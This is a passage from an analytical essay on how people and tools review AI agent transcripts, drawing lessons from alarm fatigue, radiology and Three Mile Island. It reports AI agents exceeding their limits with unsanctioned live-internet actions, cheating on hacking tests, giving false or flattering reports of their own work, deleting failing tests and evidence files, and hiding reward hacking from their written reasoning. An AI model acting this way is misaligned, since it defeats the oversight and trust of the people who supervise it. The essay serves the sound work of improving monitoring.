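CAISI combines scores because a single model sometimes raises a false alarm or misses a real case, and the combined score varies less. A simplified example shows how large the benefit could be. Let each model alone catch 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, with errors that are independent of one another. In the batch of 10,000:

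| Rule for raising an alert | Bad transcripts caught, of 10 | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| One model working alone | 8.0 | 500 |
| At least two of three models agree | 9.0 | 72 |
| Any one of three models flags it | 9.9 | 1,425 |

If models make errors independently, requiring two of three to agree before raising an alert produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed events than relying on one. That assumption is optimistic because language models learn from much of the same text, and if all three share a blind spot, the second and third add nothing.

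CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" model reviewers that follow crude rules, such as flagging every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the expected one. While developing the scanner, CAISI staff read what these reviewers flagged and refined the instructions. They accepted false alarms, which they could reduce later, to avoid missing a whole type of cheating. This order seems right because staff can correct the false alarms they see, whereas a team that begins with a strict threshold gets a short queue and learns nothing about what it left out.

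CAISI also improved the scanner without changing the threshold. The models had trouble telling whether a run had succeeded, and on hacking challenges they flagged legitimate solutions as cheating. They became significantly more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. Clearer rules in the test's prompts reduced false alarms further. Changes like these raise sensitivity, so they can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

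### People miss more when problems are rare

The arithmetic so far assumes that an analyst who opens a real alert will recognise the problem. How often that happens depends partly on how many of the alerts are real. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare. In later experiments, miss rates rose from 10% to 30% or 40% when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

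Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which 1% to 30% of images contained a target and one in which about half did. When targets were rare, people were 1.80 standard deviations more reluctant to report one (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from other things did not measurably change (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The true shift in reluctance may be smaller than 1.80, because effects were larger in small studies, a common sign of publication bias. The researchers had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that qualified.

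Professionals seem to be no less prone to the low-prevalence effect. The analysis found no significant difference between novices and experts, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Most of the rare-target conditions had a prevalence between 2% and 5%, the same range as the original threshold's queue. But the participants were searching pictures for objects. An analyst reading a transcript has to follow a sequence of events and judge what the agent was doing, and nobody seems to have measured the prevalence effect for that task.

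Reviewers may also miss a rare kind of problem in a queue that contains plenty of real ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. When an item appeared more than 1% of the time, players spotted it in 92% of cases. They spotted the 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27% of cases. Unless those 30 were also harder to recognise, the difference came from how common each item was rather than how common illegal items were overall. An analyst who confirms several cheating alerts every day might similarly overlook the year's only attempt to tamper with a monitor.

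This complicates the choice of threshold, because a stricter threshold also makes real problems a larger share of the queue. The analyst can then find more of them even though the monitor flags fewer. Suppose an analyst recognises 60% of the real problems in the queue when 4% of alerts are real, and 90% when 25% are. The original threshold flags 9 real problems, of which the analyst finds 5.4, while the strict one flags 6.8, of which the analyst finds 6.1.

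The strict threshold does better only if the analyst's hit rate rises by about a third. That is conceivable given the experiments, where misses fell from 40% to 10% in one case, raising the hit rate by half, and from 30% to 10% in another, raising it by 29%. But those gains came from moving to targets in about half the images, and targets make up only a quarter of the strict queue, so I would not expect the strict threshold to do better as a rule. Still, it looks wrong to assume, as many do, that a looser threshold is always safer if the staff can keep up.

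The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because repeatedly hearing "correct, nothing there" taught them to expect nothing. An analyst whose colleagues quickly close each alert as false gets similar feedback. Many analysts never learn whether they were right, which might protect them from this effect. But in some sorting tasks without feedback, people widened a category as real examples of it became scarce, so these analysts could start to report trivial oddities as problems.

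Most remedies for missed rare targets have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, raised the detection of rare targets, and they also raised false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which forced delays did help, so the evidence on slowing people down is mixed.

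### Long watches

Rare events also make the work dull, and people get worse at dull monitoring tasks over time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a clock face for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about one in six of these jumps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 members of the public had wandering thoughts while searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. That doesn't fit neatly with a pure shift in criterion, since someone whose mind has wandered hasn't decided to demand more evidence, but both could contribute.

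Mackworth's task is more like a developer's live supervision of an agent than an evaluator's work, because the double jump lasted only a moment and observers could not go back to it. An evaluator can take a break and return to the same transcript, but can easily skim the fortieth transcript without noticing that they have stopped reading properly.

### What hospitals did about alarms

Hospitals have been adjusting default thresholds for years. A bedside monitor usually has a limit for each reading and sometimes a delay before the alarm sounds. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes an intensive care unit that, in February 2016, lowered its oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay from 10 seconds to 15. After the change, the alarm did not sound for a patient whose oxygen level settled at 89%, or for a deeper dip that lasted 12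 seconds.

Such changes are meant to reduce alarm fatigue, in which staff hear so many alarms that they react slowly or not at all. The best-known attempt to reduce it took place on a 24-bed cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital*, the unit averaged 87,823 audible alarms a week before the change, or about one every three minutes for each bed. Afterwards, the average fell by 89% to 9,967.

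Besides raising the limits, the hospital changed how its alarms worked. Some heart-rate alarms had been set to a "warning" level, and some alarms reset themselves, so a nurse could safely assume that many would go away. A team led by Deborah Whalen removed the self-resetting alarms and raised alarms for abnormally fast or slow heart rates to "crisis", a level that required a nurse to look and act every time. According to *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* (Linson, 2014), one reason for the higher level was that only warning alarms had previously preceded life-threatening changes in heart rhythm. Nurses also adjusted the settings to individual patients.

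Linson writes that patient safety improved during the six-week trial. Fox News (2015) reported that nurses responded quickly to all the remaining alarms, which could plausibly have made patients safer. Six weeks on one unit is too little data to tell whether the change affected deaths from missed alarms, which are rare. When the hospital extended the change to all its medical and surgical units, alarms fell from 1 million a week to 400,000, a 60% reduction, which was smaller than in the trial.

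Changing the defaults was less successful at another hospital. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) studied an intensive care unit that changed the default settings of its cardiac monitors and trained its nurses to use them. This did not do enough to reduce alarm fatigue, perhaps because patients in intensive care are sicker and the unit had to keep more of its alarms.

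For safety reviewers, the hardest question from the hospital research is whether to silence correct alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* considers ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly heart rhythm. If monitors had sounded only for episodes of ten seconds or more, true alarms would have fallen by 85%. The researchers wanted manufacturers to offer this setting because staff could act on the remaining alarms.

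Doctors can make that choice because they know a good deal about which short episodes are harmless, but safety reviewers know much less about which small misdeeds matter. A monitor tuned to consequences would not have flagged the failed guesses that CAISI found on Cybench, even though those guesses are evidence of what models do when they get stuck.

### Alerts that are correct but harmless

Security analysts call an alarm a "benign trigger" when the rule correctly matched what it was designed to match but the activity was legitimate. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks, and interviewed 21 people from seven such centres. One lead analyst put the share of false positives at 99% and added, "we still have to look at them". The interviews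 suggested that most of these were benign triggers. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also the name of a command for deleting part of a database. Every sale raised an alert for a database attack, and the analysts couldn't turn the rule off because they needed it to detect real attacks.

Monitors of AI agents face the same difficulty. If a user asks a coding agent to delete an obsolete test, the deletion looks like the one in our earlier example. A stricter threshold won't separate the two, because the monitor can detect either deletion with full confidence. To tell them apart, it needs the user's request, much as CAISI's models needed the intended solution.

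The 99% is one analyst's estimate. Among the survey respondents, one said that one alert in 100 was an actual threat, and another counted 50 legitimate alerts in 200. Alahmadi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. Measured figures come from Yang, Iyer and Wang, who collected 115 million alerts from one centre between 2018 and 2022, a period with 11 known successful attacks. That is about 79,000 alerts a day and ten million per successful attack, though one attack can set off many alerts and some of the other alerts will have concerned attacks that failed.

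Analysts' own thresholds depend partly on who judges their work. Some analysts working for outside customers forwarded every suspicious alarm because they feared fines or looking incompetent. Alahmadi and colleagues also note that some centres rate analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards closing alarms rather than forwarding them. Two teams with identical monitors and alerts could therefore report very different numbers of problems.

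When a rule fires too often, the usual fix is to add an exception for the harmless case. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of security detection rules. Its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force three years later. Adding an exception solves an immediate problem, but removing one requires finding out why it was added and whether that reason still holds. Anyone who adopts the rules also gets the accumulated exceptions as default settings.

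In March 2026, outside attackers stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models, and METR ignored alarms while the attackers used up about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR (2026) explains that its staff had grown used to odd errors from model providers, many of them spurious, because they run such large evaluations. Its usage dashboard also did not show every user the requests that providers had rejected for exceeding a limit. METR has since added spending alerts and worked to remove "noise" alerts. The intruders were people, not AI agents, but the case is relevant because the staff who grew used to the errors work at an organisation whose job is to notice when AI systems misbehave.

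### When there is no alert

When a dashboard shows few or no alerts, reviewers can't tell from the count alone whether the agents behaved well or the alert threshold was strict. IT Brief UK reported that a monitor OpenAI runs over its own staff's coding agents had covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is at most one moderate alert per 10,000 runs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found each of two severe kinds of misbehaviour in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions, a rate at least 200 times higher. The two projects covered different agents and defined severity differently, so both figures could be right.

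An alert can also be missing because of a seemingly unrelated setting. The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing intended every MAX to display the message "AOA Disagree" (for "angle of attack") when the two readings differed. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display of the angle. Boeing discovered this in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, decided the missing message did not affect safety, and planned to fix it in a later software update.

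Most airlines learned of the fault only after a Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed. One of the plane's sensors was badly calibrated. Because the alert never appeared on earlier flights, crews could not report it, and mechanics lacked a clue that would have pointed to the sensor. The airline had declined an extra display and had no way of knowing that the alert would not work without it.

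Likewise, a display setting could silence the developer's script that watched agents' reasoning for words such as "pragmatic".

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a problem for which it had no dedicated alert. It was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attempt a hacking challenge in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

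The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from network monitoring, and one agent happened to have used a conspicuous route. AISI acknowledges that monitoring the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

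These events occurred in 10 of the 122 runs (8%), so they were not rare. Someone who read 20 of the finished transcripts at random would have had an 85% chance of opening at least one of the ten, though to prevent anything they would have had to read them while the tests were still under way. Neither a strict threshold nor a tired analyst explains the delay. There was no threshold to cross, because no monitor was scoring the runs for this kind of behaviour.

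AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI is also introducing monitors that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run, and someone will have to set the thresholds for doing so.

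## When the display shows what was reported, not what happened

An alert or log line on the screen can be wrong about what happened. The best-known example is from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the pressure in one of its reactors rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. Operators thought a light in the control room meant the valve had closed, but the light showed only that a signal to close it had been sent.

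The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that operators relied on the light and did not heed other signs of the leak, which lasted more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators worried that the system was filling with water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the core was severely damaged.

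The light was not the only cause. The Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. It also criticised their training and their written procedures. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. But the light is the most instructive part for display designers, because the plant had installed it to help with this problem after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

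A system's reported state is what a light, log line or message indicates, and its actual state is the condition it is really in. The two usually match, so people get used to treating them as the same. A sensor on the valve would also have given only a report, and it could have failed, but its reading would normally have changed with the valve's position, whereas the light depended only on the order. Reviewers can ask whether anything they see on their screens would look different if the event had not happened.

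### Three items in the log, two in the cart

One participant in the Magentic-UI studies made a similar mistake with a pizza order, after adding garlic puffs and fries to it. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, the agent's log listed three items as added to the shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

Magentic-UI shows the log in one panel and the browser in another, and an icon beside an action brings up the matching screenshot, so the participant could have checked. This was one order out of nine, which is weak evidence of how often people make the mistake. But it suggests that putting the evidence next to the log may not be enough if the log seems conclusive.

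Agents can make the same mistake. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes two cases in which an agent's final answer contradicted the actual state of a website, even though the agent could see the evidence at that step. In one, the page still showed a status of "pending".

### What a transcript can and can't show

Transcript viewers mostly show the reported state because most of what they display comes from the agent. The model's messages and reasoning are in the centre of the screen. A tool call shows the command the model issued, which is like the order to close the valve. The tool's output is better evidence because other software produced it, but it covers only what the agent chose to look at. Suppose our coding agent runs a command to delete a test file and the command prints nothing. Unless the agent then lists the folder,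 the transcript doesn't show whether the file is gone.

Evidence from outside the conversation, such as network traffic, file changes and the final state of the system, is usually in another tab or log, if anyone recorded it.

A reviewer who reads only the agent's closing message sees much less of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' accounts of their work with independent records and found that the accounts mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its account reverted to that plan. Closing messages may therefore be most misleading about the runs in which agents strayed furthest, which are the ones safety reviewers most need to understand.

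Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that agents gave to developers in real coding sessions. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. Agents also withdrew or corrected claims after users objected, and of the 339 that the researchers could classify, 69% overstated success. One agent reported that it had made sure a database's missing tables would exist. It had changed the code, but its routine discarded every command because each began with a comment. The user found out by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

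The transcript alone is enough to catch many of these claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the record of the preceding work. It scored 93% on a measure that balances misses against false alarms, about 13 points higher than a model with a one-line instruction. But unfolding every step would not have settled 56 of the 395 disputed claims (14%), which remained unclassified because the records didn't establish the state of the work.

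### Cheating that the model didn't mention

In July 2026, AISI published a study of how often models cheated in its hacking tests, in which a model must find a hidden string without leaving the task's scope or breaking its rules. An automated monitor read each run's reasoning and actions. All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

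| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are lower bounds. AISI tested its monitor against cases that people had found by hand and warns that it may still miss some. A monitor that reads transcripts also can't count actions missing from them. The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models may be far less likely to cheat, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026).

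AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not reliably acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was allowed. AISI notes that this could be a misunderstanding, so a misleading answer doesn't prove that the model lied.

The written reasoning was often no more helpful. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of cases, because it controls how much reasoning it writes at each step. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

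These differences can distort a comparison between models. At AISI's rates, Sol would try to cheat in 126 of 1,000 runs and Opus 4.7 in 91. If the percentages for reasoning apply equally to runs, about 76 of those Sol runs would show some sign of it in the reasoning, but at most 12 of the Opus runs would. A reviewer who looked only at reasoning would think that Sol tried to cheat at least six times as often as Opus, when it actually tried about 1.4 times as often.

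Reasoning can also be uninformative when a model misdescribes its work. *why do models task game*, which mainly studied DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that the reasoning before a misleading summary often contained no plan to deceive. Typical reasoning was "Let me summarize what I've done." It is unclear whether the model intended to mislead or was following a habit that happened to produce a false account.

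### When training changes what models write

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative without improving its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any released model, that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task.

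*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change.

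If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A dashboard that counted hacking terms would have shown a large improvement while the problem got worse.

In Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google gives this run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy should help reviewers, but they can't tell from a transcript how a developer trained the model. Cheng adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

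### Reasoning still belongs on the screen

The reasoning is still worth showing. It gave some sign of the forbidden action in 60% of Sol's cases, and after the training that Google describes, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. Reasoning can also show what an action alone can't. For example, AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

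The mistake is to treat clean reasoning as evidence of a clean run. Suppose that honest runs never contain a suspicious passage. Before reading anything, a reviewer should put the chance that a Sol run includes attempted cheating at 12.6%. If the reasoning contains no sign of it, the chance falls to

0.126 × 0.40 / (0.126 × 0.40 + 0.874) ≈ 5.5%

For Opus 4.7, the same calculation shows a drop from 9.1% to only 8.0%, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from clean reasoning by that model. A viewer could at least mark the actions for which the model wrote no reasoning, so that reviewers know to judge them by other evidence.

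### Independent evidence

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested how much other evidence adds. One AI judge read the transcript of an agent's run. Another never saw the transcript but could inspect the files, accounts and other data that the agent left behind. Across three test environments, 127 runs contained real harm and got a verdict from both judges:

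| | Transcript judge caught the harm | Transcript judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| State judge caught the harm | 66 | 33 |
| State judge missed it | 10 | 18 |

The transcript judge caught 60% of the harms, the state judge caught 78%, and at least one of them caught 86%. In one run that only the state judge caught, the agent replaced the user's payment card with a decoy, which looked like an ordinary edit in the transcript. Most of the harms that only the transcript judge caught involved an agent following an instruction it should have refused, without leaving any change behind.

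The extra catches came with more false alarms. In the one environment with enough harmless runs to measure this, the transcript judge wrongly flagged 6 of 86 and the state judge wrongly flagged 14. Flagging a run if either judge flags it would produce between 14 and 20 false alarms. Some of these may have been real harms, because the people who labelled the runs worked from the transcripts.

Giving one judge both kinds of evidence worked less well than using two judges. In 150 runs, the combined judge made about half as many checks as the state judge (12.6 per run, compared with 24.1), and Setia and colleagues found that it missed more harms. The transcript may have made further checking seem unnecessary, much as the log did for the person ordering pizza. If people behave the same way, a reviewer should inspect the final state and write down a first judgement before reading the agent's account.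 This is a guess based on an experiment on models, but it would be easy to test on people.

A snapshot of the final state is also incomplete. The state judge missed one deletion because it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. The same problem would arise with our coding agent's test, so the reviewer needs a copy of the files from before the run for comparison.

Sometimes even a before-and-after comparison doesn't show what happened. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) placed agents in workspaces where they could unknowingly run planted code, which left a marker file when it ran. The code ran in 62 trials, but the agents' final reports mentioned the security problem in only 13, and some of those falsely denied that the code had run. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Luna deleted the marker, and in another it overwrote the marker with a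 summary of its task. Another agent, which never ran the code, happened to save its own report where the marker would have been. The researchers could tell these cases apart only because they had independent logs of every file change.

The most useful addition to a transcript viewer would probably be a short panel, visible by default, listing the files the run created, changed or deleted and the outside addresses it contacted. Network monitoring gave the first warning in AISI's July incident. The panel should also show the final state of whatever the task was about, such as a cart or a database, and where each item came from. Showing "Agent reported: 3 items" next to "Cart after the run: 2 items" would make the pizza error hard to miss.

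The agent should not have access to the software that collects this evidence. *StateAct* (2026) applies a similar rule when it checks whether an agent has finished a task. Its checker can inspect the task and the machine but not the agent's messages. It must find the real file or database that the task concerns, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a separate file the agent made.

Having a model investigate the final state can be expensive compared with listing changed files. In one environment, Setia and colleagues' state judge cost about 51 cents a run with GPT-4.1 and 4 cents with a DeepSeek model. They advise against running it continuously. They suggest using it once on a wide range of tasks to find harms that the existing checks miss, then writing cheap automatic checks for those harms.

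Before the run begins, someone has to arrange to record what happens. At Three Mile Island, investigators had a lot of useful data from a recorder that the reactor's manufacturer had installed temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed. The regulator had not required such a recorder.

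## Pass marks, highlights and machine verdicts

Even a complete recording helps only if someone looks at it, and a mark on the screen can make reviewers think they don't need to. After our coding agent deletes the test its code could not pass, all the remaining tests pass, and a dashboard may well show a green tick beside the run. Other tools highlight passages that a scanner found suspicious, or put a language model's verdict at the top of the transcript. Reviewers tend to pay less attention to the unmarked parts, even though the marks remove nothing from the record.

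### How a mark changes what people see

Most of the evidence comes from radiology, where computer-aided detection software has long marked areas of an X-ray that might contain a cancer. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes two ways these marks can mislead. People look at the marked area first and examine the rest less, and a mark can also affect how they judge something they have already found. In one experiment, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when the software had marked a different spot, although the same laboratory has not found this every time.

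The effect on decisions is the more difficult one for safety review, because careful reading doesn't protect against it. A reviewer could read the step where the agent deletes the test, see that the scanner left it uncoloured, and conclude that the deletion was routine cleanup.

Spending less time on unmarked material is often sensible. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, AI help saved radiologists an average of 18.0 seconds on each mammogram (breast X-ray) without a cancer and 11.1 seconds on each one with a cancer. Trainees also found a larger share of the cancers when they had AI help. Spending less time is a problem only when the software fails to mark something that matters.

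### Missing what is in plain view

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in a series of scans. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not see it, and eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it.

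Radiologists miss medical findings in the same way that they miss gorillas, which they have no reason to look for. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) describes a study in which 33 of 50 radiologists searching for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass, even though no software had marked the scan as clear.

Highlighting may make this worse. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model of a head, some with a plain view and others with the important structures outlined. The outlines made the steering more accurate. But only one of the 15 people with outlines noticed either of two unexpected problems, a loose screw and a displaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 with the plain view. A later study found no such effect when surgeons only watched a video, possibly because they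 didn't have to steer anything. Hults and colleagues warn that many of these studies don't strictly measure inattentional blindness. For example, someone who has spotted the screw may start looking for other surprises.

What people are looking for strongly affects what they notice. In a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, specialists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. A second reviewer with a different list of concerns may therefore add more than one with the same list.

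*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* argues the opposite, that AI could reduce inattentional blindness by highlighting every anomaly it detects. This is plausible for problems the software can recognise. But highlighting doesn't help reviewers notice misbehaviour that no scanner was written to detect, and highlights elsewhere in the transcript could draw their attention away from it.

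### Taking silence as clearance

Automation bias is a different mistake, in which the reviewer knows what to look for but takes the lack of a machine flag as evidence that it isn't there. The best-known demonstration came about by accident. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied how often people err when detection software does. They showed 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, to 20 professional mammogram readers in Britain. They chose the cases so that the software had failed to mark 20 of the cancers correctly. The readers did so badly that the researchers recruited another 19 to read the same cases without the software's prompts.

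| What the software did with the cancer | Recalled by readers with prompts | Recalled by readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Without those, readers with prompts recalled 33% of the cancers in unmarked cases, and readers without prompts recalled 54%. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, so the readers without prompts may have been better at the task. But the gap was widest in the cases the software left unmarked, as automation bias would predict. Readers with prompts also correctly cleared more of the unmarked cases without cancer (94%, compared with 88%), so they seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as reassurance whether or not there was a cancer.

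That habit had probably served them well in an earlier trial, which all 20 had taken part in. A third of all cases in that trial were cancers, compared with only about one in seven of the unmarked cases. In the new set, one in three of the unmarked cases was a cancer, and the researchers had not told the readers that the software would do worse. Of the ten who later returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as before. Reviewers could make the same mistake if they learn to trust a scanner on one AI model and then use it on a new model that misbehaves in ways the scanner doesn't recognise.

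The earlier trial found that prompts made no significant difference to readers' average performance, but an average effect near zero doesn't rule out harm on the cases the software gets wrong.

Recent studies find that wrong verdicts still sway professionals, though experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the effect may be smaller in practice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans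 as unremarkable without false marks, but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable either way.

People don't always defer to a machine more than to a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) studied radiologists who gave a second opinion after a first from either a person or an AI system. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a person), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

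### Code that passes its checks

Reading mammograms is very different from reviewing transcripts, but a recent experiment found a similar pattern among people supervising a coding agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect that the automated checks missed for another, and code that failed the checks for the third, where a comment explained the problem. Participants could not submit a task until the checks passed, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

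Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the pass mark, but in 23 of those it was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code was meant to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of these they misread it.

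Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs, so five more minutes of checking might not have been enough to catch the missed defects. Participants also spent a larger share of the successful reviews not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by how busy they looked could easily favour those who missed the defect.

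Confidence was a poor guide to success, but people's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat better. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparisons within one person, since some people rate everything highly. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

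A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came straight after a task that had failed its checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11 (9%). This is weak evidence because the second group had only six people. Also, if the extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, the rate when the silent defect came before the visible failure. The drop to 9% suggests that chance played a part, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

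The study doesn't isolate the effect of the pass mark, because every silent defect came with one. Isolating it would require showing some participants the same faulty code with no check result. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, so 39% shouldn't be read as a general rate. But the experiment does show that people can know a check is limited, do extra checking of their own and still feel sure of faulty work.

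### Judges that don't notice what is missing

In that experiment, the pass mark came from ordinary software tests. Pass marks increasingly come from language models acting as judges, and these judges also miss certain kinds of error. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compare an AI-written medical note with the transcript of the consultation. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. The copy left out a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered something in 202.

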